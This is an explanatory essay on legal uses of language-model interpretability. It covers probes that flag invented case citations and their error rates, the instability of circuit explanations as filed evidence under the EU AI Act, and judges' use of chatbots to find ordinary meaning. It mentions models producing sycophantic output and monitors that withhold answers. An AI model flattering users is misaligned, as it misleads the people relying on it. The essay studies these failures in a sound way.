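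The probe's scores depend on how accurate Claude's labels are. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84 percent of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling process caught 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the correct items. The probe may therefore have been right in some cases that were scored as mistakes, and some of its apparent successes may come from learning patterns in how Claude labels items. The researchers also gave no separate score for court cases, so we can't treat 78 percent as the detection rate for invented opinions.

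In another experiment, monitoring software stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 761 of every 1,000 short factual questions, getting 212 right and 549 wrong. With the monitor, it attempted 191, getting about 96 right and 95 wrong. The monitor removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues concluded that the probes were not yet reliable enough for practical use.

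The adapters can also change the model's answers. In one configuration, they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9 to 63.4 percent. A different training method avoided this loss with almost no effect on detection. A vendor that adds such a probe to a research product should still retest the whole product, because earlier error rates may no longer apply.

### Later detectors and unfamiliar material

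In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe, leaving the model itself unchanged. On trivia questions, this raised the detector's AUC for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.755 to 0.868. The method also worked well on activations read before the model had written its answer, so a product could in principle search a database at that point instead of letting the model guess.

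The gains largely disappeared on unfamiliar material. Using Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. The AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, and 0.51 is barely better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues had found much better transfer. Their strongest probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 on medical conversations and 0.88 on mathematics problems, although its training included neither dataset.

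The difference may come from how broad the training material was. Obeso's team trained its probes on long answers about many subjects, including medicine, while the probes that failed were trained on only two narrow kinds of question. A lawyer can't tell from the AUC alone which kind of probe a vendor has built. A probe that does well on federal appellate decisions might do badly on county ordinances or foreign judgments, so a firm would need results from its own kind of work.

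*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes separate probes for the different parts of an academic reference, trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B. Some parts, such as the author list, are wrong more often than others. Legal citations have a similar structure, so a legal version could score the case name, volume, page, court and year separately. A lawyer would then see whether the probes flagged the whole case or only the page number, which need different checks.

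Many legal products retrieve real opinions before the model writes, so the main danger with them is that the model will describe a real case falsely. *CORTEX* (2026) is a detector for these retrieval-based answers, and one competing method identifies sparse autoencoder features associated with hallucinations. Detection seems harder in this setting. A method that reads a second model's activations scored an AUC of 0.733 on a standard set of retrieval-based answers, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026).

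Detecting an invention also doesn't supply the right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, researchers could use probes to flag hallucinations but not to steer the models toward correct answers. This is compatible with Ferrando's experiments, which steered models toward refusing or inventing, not toward correct answers. If a model never learned of a case that supports the lawyer's argument, or no such case exists, no change to the model's activations will produce a real citation.

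### Internal signals in legal prediction

In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) tested internal signals on a legal task that didn't involve citations. They gave three small open models the text of a case and asked for a one-word prediction. In one dataset, the models predicted whether India's Supreme Court would accept or reject an appeal, which the researchers describe as a bail decision. In the other, the models predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. On their own, the models were right only 54 to 61 percent of the time.

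The researchers trained a small classifier to tell right predictions from wrong ones, using the activations behind the first word of each prediction. Most versions had an AUC above 0.85. They then used the classifier either to withhold predictions it classified as wrong or to switch them to the opposite answer.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the Indian cases, switching raised accuracy from 54.84 percent to 74.85 percent. Withholding raised it to 84.52 percent, but the system then answered only 43 percent of the questions. The system withheld 85 percent of the wrong predictions and 34 percent of the right ones. The classifier had scored an AUC of 0.95 on held-out cases from the training collection. A classifier with that score would normally withhold fewer correct predictions, so it probably did worse on the separate test cases.

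These results are weaker evidence of an internal "doubt" signal than they appear. When only two answers are possible, knowing that a prediction is wrong means knowing the right answer. The classifier was trained on about 3,000 Indian cases with known outcomes, so it may have learned to predict outcomes from the model's representation of the facts rather than to detect doubt. Santra and colleagues compared the combined system only with the unaided model. Comparing it with a classifier trained directly on the outcomes would help separate the two explanations.

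A lawyer who wants better predictions may not care which is true. The difference matters for invented citations, because a classifier that has learned how one court tends to rule can't be expected to detect that a case doesn't exist.

### Forty citations, two of them invented

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two of the cases are invented. A probe catches 80 percent of inventions and wrongly flags 10 percent of real cases, which is slightly better than the best result in the table above. On average it flags

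0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 38 = 1.6 + 3.8 = 5.4 citations

so the lawyer sees five or six warnings, most of them false. If the probe's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one invented case is

1 − 0.8² = 36 percent

A lawyer who reads only the flagged cases therefore has a 36 percent chance of filing a brief with an invented case in it. Each unflagged citation has only about a 1.2 percent chance of being invented, but the brief has about 35 of them. With the 78 percent detection rate from the experiment, the chance of missing at least one invented case rises to 39 percent.

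The same warnings are useful to a lawyer who plans to read every case. The flagged group has a 96 percent chance of containing at least one of the invented cases, so a lawyer who starts there will probably learn within the first half hour that the draft is unreliable, and may decide to redo the research instead of repairing it. Starting with the flagged cases adds almost no work, because the lawyer would have had to read the false alarms anyway.

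A brief with 40 real citations would get four false flags on average, and only about 1.5 percent of such briefs would get none. After a few months of mostly false warnings, a busy lawyer may stop paying attention to them. The vendor could raise the threshold to reduce warnings, but the probe would then miss more invented citations.

A database lookup is usually better than a probe for finding out whether a case exists. In Liu's test of citation checkers, the GPT-5 agent caught every nonexistent case. A probe is more useful where a lookup is unavailable or inconclusive, as with an unpublished decision that the free databases lack. It can also check details that have no database entry. In one of Obeso's legal examples, the probe flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego".

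### What a lawyer trusts in a probe

Although a probe reads a model's internal activity, a lawyer would have no reason to trust it without an error rate measured in tests, because nobody can tell by inspecting the numbers in w whether the probe will flag *Harlan*. Obeso and colleagues did not try to show that the activity their probes read causes the inventions, so their probes don't count as mechanistic explanations by the standard that Barez and colleagues use.

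The causal research also suggests where a probe is likely to fail. If a signal tracks familiarity, it may wrongly flag real opinions that are new or obscure, and it may miss invented case names built from familiar parts, such as a well-known airline and a common surname. A firm could usefully add such cases to its tests, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. The paper that Claude credited to Karpathy was real and famous, so a signal based on familiar titles might not have revealed the error. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a similar problem in Arabic, where the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the familiarity features still affected its answers in the usual way, even though the model had learned something false. In a brief, a real case cited for the opposite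 of its holding could also look familiar. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for errors about how real things are related. Most misrepresentations of legal authority are errors of this kind.

Most lawyers could not run such a probe themselves because they have no access to a closed model's activations. Santra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. The vendor would have to build the probe, update it when the model changes, and report its error rate honestly.

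A firm can partly get around this by feeding the finished text to an open model and running a probe on that model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on other models' answers, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the model used to train the probes. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest detector model usually worked best, even on text written by another model.

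But a probe used this way no longer provides evidence about why the closed model wrote *Harlan*. It indicates whether the text resembles errors as the open model represents them, and a smaller model may have learned about fewer real cases than the model it is checking. The probe is then another automated checker that doesn't look anything up, and a firm should compare its error rate with those of checkers that do.

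## A test of circuit explanations as filed evidence

A firm can measure a probe's error rate because each warning is about a case that someone can look up. A circuit explanation can't be checked this way, because nobody has an independent record of why a model wrote a particular word. Courts have the same problem with other kinds of expert opinion, but they can still ask whether a second competent expert with the same materials would reach the same conclusion.

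The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts who used the same software to find circuits in the same model would write compatible statements for such a document. For the one model and task tested, they usually would not.

### How an analyst finds a circuit

The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model has 156 main components, joined by 32,491 connections in Mahale's representation. A circuit is a subset of those connections.

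To test whether a connection matters, an analyst runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, perhaps with a third name in place of the second "John". The analyst then runs the original again, replacing the signal on that connection with the one from the altered sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops, the connection matters.

Repeating this for 32,491 connections and many sentences is slow, so analysts usually estimate the effects:

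estimated effect ≈ (signal on altered sentence − signal on original) × (change in preference per unit of signal)

The software can calculate the second factor for every connection at once. The analyst keeps the connections with the largest effects, replaces the signals on all the others, and checks how well the remaining circuit reproduces the model's behavior.

### Seven choices and a fixed rule

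An analyst has to make several choices along the way, and published work supports more than one answer to each. Mahale varied seven of them:

1. The quantity used to score the connections (seven options)
2. What replaces a removed signal, such as zero or an average (seven)
3. How to alter the sentence, where the replacement method needs an altered one (four)
4. The metric for judging a finished circuit (four)
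5. How well a circuit must do on that metric (three)
6. The wording of the sentences (two)
7. The random sample of sentences (five)

The choices combine into 18,480 complete sets, which Mahale calls specifications. A software fault made one of the seven scoring options crash every time, which left 15,840. Mahale published the plan and the thresholds for success before running the main experiment.

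A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of whether it lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers and whether it used few, some or many components (sparse, moderate or distributed). This gives nine possible statements, such as "mainly late layers, sparse". Mahale did not use a language model to write them because its wording would have added variation of its own.

The flip rate F is the chance that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

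F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten analyses produce four different statements, reached by 4, 3, 2 and 1 analyses respectively. The sum is 4×3 + 3×2 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 20, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 20/90, or about 78 percent. Most pairs of analysts disagree, even though four of the ten agree with one another.

### How often the statements disagreed

For 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the required standard. The other 7,561 produced statements that disagreed in 73.2 percent of pairs. The most common statements were "early layers, distributed", at 41.1 percent, and "late layers, sparse", at 28.5 percent. Ignoring size, 47.9 percent of the statements referred to early layers and 43.6 percent to late ones. Two analysts picked at random would therefore contradict each other about early and late layers about 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.479 × 0.436).

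Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if it is the most common one among the defensible analyses and its share of them is at least 1 − α, where α is the regulator's tolerance for disagreement. Even a generous tolerance of 20 percent requires a share of at least 80 percent. A simpler statement, meant for a person affected by an AI decision and with only two possible answers, also failed, with a share of 72.9 percent.

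If a regulator required every analyst to use the same metric, disagreement would fall to 59.4 percent. Standardizing any one of the other six choices instead would leave it above 70 percent, and the sample of sentences made almost no difference.

Circuit size had a bigger effect than any of the seven choices. Some circuits had 10 connections and others had 10,000, and a circuit that large is bound to be "distributed". When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1 percent.

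That figure removes an obvious distortion, but it includes many circuits whose statements could hardly disagree. More than a third of the successful specifications led to circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and these all produced the same statement. A circuit that contains nearly a third of the model's connections explains very little. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34 and 58 percent of pairs of full statements disagreed.

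### How far the result reaches

GPT-2 small is far smaller than the models behind legal products, and choosing between two names is much simpler than citing a case. Mahale planned a second experiment on Pythia-160m, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Even the same result there would be weak evidence about large models.

The discarded specifications also distort the sample. Comprehensiveness measures how much the behavior suffers when the circuit is removed, and almost none of the specifications using it were discarded. Sufficiency measures how much of the behavior the circuit can produce alone, and 78 percent of the specifications using it were discarded. As a result, comprehensiveness made up a quarter of the original design but 52 percent of the surviving statements. Because the metrics measure different things, part of the disagreement may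 be between analysts who are both right. But the discards don't create the disagreement. If "no acceptable circuit" counted as a tenth statement, the flip rate would still be about 67 percent.

Statements from the discovered circuits disagreed on 27.5 percent of pairs, compared with 42.3 percent for circuits of equal size that Mahale drew at random. So an analyst who finds a circuit has learned something about the model, though perhaps not enough to sign a statement about where the behavior happens.

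The flip rate is also limited because it gives every combination of choices equal weight. Real analysts tend to copy the default settings of popular software, so two of them would probably agree more often than Mahale's figure suggests. Litigation tends to increase disagreement, because each side hires its own expert, who can choose among defensible settings after seeing which ones help the client. In court, the frequency of disagreement may matter less than the fact that respectable methods can support both "early" and "late".

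### Whether different circuits can all be right

The disagreement would be harmless if the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the best evidence for this. They studied a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others.

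The circuits looked different, as though the models used a separate method for rare words. But connections found only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models that did use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

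Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable in this sense by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of sentences. Since each was right about some share of the time, chance alone would produce about 59.7 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so these circuits were not doing the same job.

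The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale mainly changed the method. A careful analyst who repeats one procedure may keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while a second analyst using different settings finds something else. Mahale's circuits also varied in accuracy, from 51 to 95 percent depending on size. A careful analyst would probably refuse to file a circuit that gets about half the sentences wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how often the accurate circuits would differ from one another.

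A more basic problem is also that a model may not have one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced the behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 possible interpretations each. More data or a better search could not have singled out one explanation, because all of them met the field's usual criteria.

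Whether that matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to change a model's behavior can use any explanation that predicts what the change will do. A court deciding what caused an error needs more, since two explanations that both fit may imply that different people are at fault.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right but that their methods made direct comparison impossible. Peer review had not exposed the problem, so a judge could not safely treat publication as proof that an account was correct.

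### Larger models and steadier methods

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested the stability of circuits in somewhat larger models, with mixed results. They treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. They drew 100 new samples from each dataset, found a circuit for each sample, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Circuits from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, were less stable than those from GPT-2 small.

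Some of this variation comes from the approximations that make the search fast, and better methods can reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a scoring method that, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, was at least as stable as the leading one when the data were resampled. But the method did not remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, sentences from two groups of templates for the same grammar task activated circuits with almost no overlap. If this also happens in legal research tools, an explanation of how a model answers "Find a case holding that…" may not apply when a lawyer asks "What authority supports…".

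*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most favorable recent result. It examines how models with up to 4 billion parameters distinguish living things from objects. Repeating the circuit search with three random seeds and different subsets of the data gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. This is good evidence that one procedure can give repeatable answers. However, the random sample was the choice that mattered least in Mahale's experiment, so stability across seeds doesn't show that another analyst's procedure would give the same circuit.

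Changing a circuit can have a consistent effect even when the circuit identified varies between samples. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits in Gemma-2-2B to reduce toxic and sycophantic output. Circuits from two samples had an overlap of only 0.58 to 0.77, but they reduced unwanted output by nearly the same amount. An expert could therefore have good grounds to testify that an intervention reduced invented citations, but much weaker grounds to name the components responsible.

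All of these experiments used models much smaller than the ones lawyers rent. Larger models may have more stable circuits, but the comparison between GPT-2 small and Llama gives no reason to assume they do.

### What the AI Act requires, and from whom

Mahale based the statements on the Act's rules for technical documentation in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It must also assess human oversight of the system, including technical measures that help users interpret its output. Separately, Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role.

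Circuits could help supply this information, but the Act doesn't clearly call for them. The "general logic" is part of a list of design specifications that also includes the main design choices and what the system is supposed to optimize. A provider could probably write all of this without tracing a circuit. Annex IV is more specific about behavioral evidence, requiring testing procedures, accuracy metrics, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. So Mahale's result is a warning to providers that want to file a circuit explanation, but it doesn't show that providers can't comply with the Act.

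These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, starts the duties for such uses on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028.

A lawyer who uses AI to draft a brief is normally outside these duties because the Act treats the lawyer as a deployer, meaning a user of the system, and because a drafting tool for lawyers is not normally a high-risk system. Recital 71 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that authorities need the documentation to trace how a system was developed, verify that it complies, and monitor it later. The provider is better placed to supply this information because it knows how it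 trained and tested the system, while the lawyer usually knows only what the provider has disclosed.

Duties under the EU AI Act depend on how the AI is used. A law firm that screens job applicants with AI could be the deployer of a high-risk system and might owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86. The Act's high-risk list also covers tools meant to help judges research and interpret the law, but very similar software used by a lawyer may not be covered.

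European firms that use ordinary drafting tools have a lighter duty to support their staff's "AI literacy". The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the 2026 amendment requires only that they take measures to support it. For these firms, this is the Act's closest equivalent to the American duty of competence. Training staff on how a tool fails would seem to satisfy it without any explanation of circuits.

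### What an opposing expert would ask for

A circuit explanation could still come before American courts as expert evidence. Suppose a law firm sues the vendor of a research tool that invented a case, *Harlan v. Coastal Freight Co.* The vendor's expert testifies that circuit analysis traced the fake case to an unusual phrase in the firm's prompt, and that the firm was therefore at fault.

To repeat the analysis, the firm's expert would first need the exact version of the model, access to its internals, the prompts, the code and every setting. If the vendor treats the model as a trade secret, the judge might allow access under a confidentiality order. Without access, the other side can criticize the explanation but can't test it.

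The firm should also ask how many analyses the vendor's expert tried. An expert who runs 40 and reports only the one that blames the prompt can mislead the court even if they describe it accurately. A plan dated before the analysis would help rule this out, as Mahale's did. The expert should also report how much of the range of defensible settings supports the conclusion. In their paper on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a minimum average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable.

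Lan and colleagues list further checks. The analyst should run the same method on a random or scrambled model, where it should find nothing meaningful. The explanation should also hold for new inputs. The analyst should report failures as well as successes and confirm causes by intervening on the model.

If each side offers a different circuit, the judge can't choose between them by score alone. The usual score, called faithfulness, measures how closely a circuit's output matches the model's when the analyst replaces everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size on four language tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method, the higher-scoring circuit was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Part of the reason is that replacing the outside signals also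 changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit can score well because it works on these artificial inputs, even if it is worse at matching the model's answers.

Testing predictions is a better way to choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count "fruitfulness", or success on data that was not available when the explanation was written, among the most important virtues for making that choice. In the *Harlan* lawsuit, if the vendor's account is right, ordinary wording would have produced fewer invented cases. Either expert could test this by sending the tool requests with and without the unusual phrase. If the tool invents cases equally often, that is strong evidence against the explanation, however convincing the circuit looks. If it invents far more cases with the phrase, the vendor has a good argument that the phrase contributed, and the circuit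 adds only an account of how.

The vendor would have to show that the method is reliable and was reliably applied to get the testimony admitted under Rule 702, or the analysis alone under the draft Rule 707. Mahale's results give a judge good reason to ask for a stability analysis of the model and behavior in dispute, though they don't prove that every circuit analysis fails this test.

### Agreement is not accuracy

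A practical advantage of Mahale's filing test is that a regulator doesn't need to decide which settings are correct. The filer lists the defensible ones, publishes the code that turns circuits into statements, and reports how many of the analyses agree. The weakness is that the filer draws up the list, so a vendor could leave out settings that produce awkward answers, and someone on the other side would have to notice. Mahale requires a published source for each setting, which makes the list easier to defend but doesn't show whether any settings were left out.

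High agreement can also mean very little. Mahale's largest circuits agreed completely because each covered so much of the model. If a bar association or regulator prescribed every setting, all competent analysts would file nearly the same statement, and it could still be wrong. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to distrust a filing, but even when agreement is high, the filing's predictions still need to be tested.

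Behavioral tests involve judgment too. In the Stanford-led study of legal research tools, a fourth reviewer agreed with the original label on 41 of 48 answers, and two firms could reasonably define a hallucination differently. But people can usually settle a disagreement about an output by checking the source. If two reviewers disagree about whether *Harlan* exists, they can open volume 612 to page 448. Two analysts who disagree about early and late layers can only run further analyses of the same model, which involve choosing more settings.

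A bar authority considering circuit explanations could reasonably ask vendors to turn each one into a warning for users, such as "this tool invents more cases when the prompt names a court", and to publish the test results that support it.

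## Using AI to interpret legal texts, where there is no answer to check against

A lawyer who asks a model whether "landscaping" in an insurance contract includes installing a trampoline cannot check the answer in a case reporter. Courts often face such questions. Many American judges begin with a text's ordinary meaning, roughly how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. To find it, they usually rely on intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or databases of real usage. Since 2024, a few have also asked chatbots.

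### What judges have asked

The practice began with Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. The parties disputed whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy, according to the opinion reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). The court did not have to decide, because Snell lost on another ground. His application for the policy had denied any construction of recreational or playground equipment, as Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* explains.

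In a separate opinion, Newsom described asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified. ChatGPT said it did. Newsom proposed only that judges consider whether models might help them. His reason, quoted in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), was that models train on everything from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads" and so can predict how ordinary people use words.

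Newsom was more careful in *United States v. Deleon*, also from 2024, where the question was whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them. He put each query to three models ten times and described models as an aid to dictionaries. In an animal cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked a model whether a dog would suffer harm if its owner left it in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. Deahl was testing a claim about common knowledge, according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026).

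Supporters argue that models can cheaply approximate the majority's reading of a text and stop judges from choosing whichever dictionary suits them. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman have proposed using models to interpret contracts. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky went further and had Anthropic's model Claude decide entire Supreme Court cases.

### How the answers shift

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) put Newsom's two questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the wording of the first answer influenced the second. When the model introduced its examples of landscaping with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example", the ratio of yes to no answers about the trampoline rose by 32.6 percent.

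They also ran the questions 1,000 times on a version of GPT-3.5, using both Newsom's wording and a casual rewording that began "whats landscaping mean?"

| Wording | Yes | No | Noncommittal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Casual | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

Definite answers favored classifying the trampoline as landscaping by about 1.6 to 1 with Newsom's wording, but were against it by more than 6 to 1 with the casual wording.

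Even people's names affected the model's answers. In a dispute over a prenuptial agreement, the question was whether the first or second divorce filing fixed the length of the marriage. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 49.0 percent of the time when Jennie was paying Mark, but 18.3 percent when Mark was paying Jennie.

Purushothama's team ran a much larger test, with 138 insurance scenarios, 15 models and nine wordings of each question. One wording ended "yes or no?", another "no or yes?", and others asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered. Models gave the same judgment for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the basic question.

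The figure of nine in 2,070 overstates the problem, because double negatives confuse people too and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4 gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up, by Dawson Petersen and two members of the same team, in which rewording had relatively little effect on GPT-5 with reasoning, but the model's judgments still matched human judgments poorly. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reports that when three frontier models answered legal questions, the effect of plainer or more distressed language depended on the model and the area of law, and one model was almost unaffected. Newer models will probably answer more consistently, but their answers may still differ from what most people would say.

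### Comparing models with people

Surveys offer a partial check. Each of the 138 insurance scenarios had about 30 human judgments. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 83 percent of the scenarios, even with the cutoff between yes and no chosen to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61 percent. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

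Kruse (2026) reports a much better match. Kruse had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", and the simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones. That doesn't prove they were the same, and the model may have seen the survey in training, a concern Kruse discusses. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared an older model with the same survey. Three of their four ways of asking gave results significantly different from the human ones, and they needed the survey to find out which way worked.

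### The argument for a causal account

In *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, a post on the University of Bristol Law School's blog, Václav Janeček, a lecturer at the school, argues that benchmark scores are not enough. He points out that lawyers have accepted methods for justifying a reading of a text, but no accepted method for using generative AI to produce one. He argues that nobody can show that a model's output came from interpretation without knowing what happens inside the model. Lawyers therefore need "a robust causal theory of how the model operates in a mechanistic sense", and he looks to mechanistic interpretability to supply it.

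Janeček also proposes a more limited use of models, in which the lawyer interprets the rule and the model only helps to rank the interpretations. For the rule "no vehicles in the park", a lawyer might write three readings that ban, respectively, motorized transport, everything on wheels except wheelchairs, and anything that can carry people or goods. Software would then use the model's internal representations to estimate how closely each reading relates to the rule.

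Arbel and Hoffman had already tried something similar on insurance claims from Hurricane Katrina, where the question was whether "flood" includes man-made floods. Models represent text as vectors, or lists of numbers, and Arbel and Hoffman measured how close the policy's clause was to various causes of flooding. A common measure of the similarity of two vectors u and v, seen from a reference point r, is

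similarity = (u − r)·(v − r) / (‖u − r‖ × ‖v − r‖)

The choice of r can change the similarity a great deal. For example, the similarity of u = (3, 1) and v = (3, −1) is 0.8 when measured from (0, 0), but −1 when measured from (3, 0), because from there they point in opposite directions.

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the flood analysis with the same models and terms, changing only the reference point and the way of scaling the results. Each of the four combinations gave a different result. The original choices mixed natural and man-made causes together, which suggested that "flood" covers both, but the two groups separated when both choices were changed. Janeček's proposal would need a good reason for each such choice, much as analysts need reasons for the choices they make when tracing circuits.

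### Why accuracy cannot certify an explanation

Janeček is right that a good score doesn't reveal how a model reached its answers. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a general proof. They are concerned with claims about people, such as an employer's inference that an applicant lacks diligence, but the reasoning also applies to words. Let o be everything an observer can record and z the hidden cause. Any proposed link q between them gives

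p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing over z always gives back p(o), whatever q is. Explanations that contradict each other can therefore fit the same observations perfectly.

Suppose a model agrees with the survey majority on 83 of 100 words. It may have learned how people use those words, or it may be reproducing dictionary definitions from its training data that agree with the majority equally often. If both explanations predict the same answers, the score cannot show which is true, and testing more words will help only if the explanations predict different answers for some of them. Purushothama's team suspects that models draw mostly on what people say about language, as in dictionaries and online discussions, and less on how people use it.

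Mechanistic research can sometimes decide between competing explanations of a model's answers, because changing something inside the model produces a new kind of evidence. If suppressing the features for dictionary definitions left the answers unchanged, it would be much less likely that the model was relying on those definitions.

But even a complete account of the computation would not give Janeček everything he wants. Mukundan and colleagues point out that access to a model's code and parameters can help explain an output without establishing what the output "legitimately tells us about the world". Even if researchers traced every step from "landscaping" to "yes", they would still need evidence about policyholders to show that those steps reflect how policyholders understand the word.

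Janeček also asks for too much if the claim is only a prediction. Explaining an outcome or intervening in it requires causal knowledge, but predicting it does not always. A lawyer who says "most people would call this landscaping" can support that with the model's record on similar words, provided the words are in fact similar. Contract disputes are often about an unusual use of a word, which makes the similarity hard to show.

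### Reasons an opponent can attack

Another response to Janeček is that the lawyer doesn't have to rely on the model at all. Suppose a model suggests arguing that Snell's retaining wall is landscaping because homeowners normally hire landscapers to build such walls. The lawyer can support this with trade catalogs and dictionary entries, and the insurer can reply that a wall built to hold a trampoline is part of the trampoline. The judge can weigh both points without knowing who thought of them, because the argument would be just as good if it came from an associate or an old treatise.

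This reply separates the source of an argument from its merits, which seems right for an argument that a model has proposed. Janeček himself writes of lawyers that "internal mental processes are not what we are interested in", because the justification they can give to others is what counts. It is hard to see why a model's internal processes should matter more when a lawyer has adopted its suggestion and can defend it. *Speaking of Language* (2026) suggests that judges could use models to generate arguments for and against a position, as long as they critically evaluate every claim.

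A lawyer can already ask a model for the best argument on each side, in separate conversations that don't reveal which side the client is on. The lawyer should then check the authorities and drop any point that can't be defended without mentioning the model. A mechanistic account would help if it revealed a good reading that the model had left out, for example because the prompt named the client. But the lawyer could probably find that reading by asking again as the opponent.

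The reply is weaker for judges than for lawyers, who aren't expected to record in a brief how they arrived at the client's position. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a judicial decision needs good-faith reasoning behind it as well as a persuasive text. For example, a decision would not be legitimate if the judge let a pet octopus choose the winner and then wrote an excellent opinion.

### A model's answer as evidence of usage

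The source matters much more if the brief says "ChatGPT classifies this as landscaping", because the model's answer is then the reason given for the interpretation. The value of that answer depends on how well the model reflects ordinary usage. An opponent can't attack the answer on its merits, because its only support is that the model produced it.

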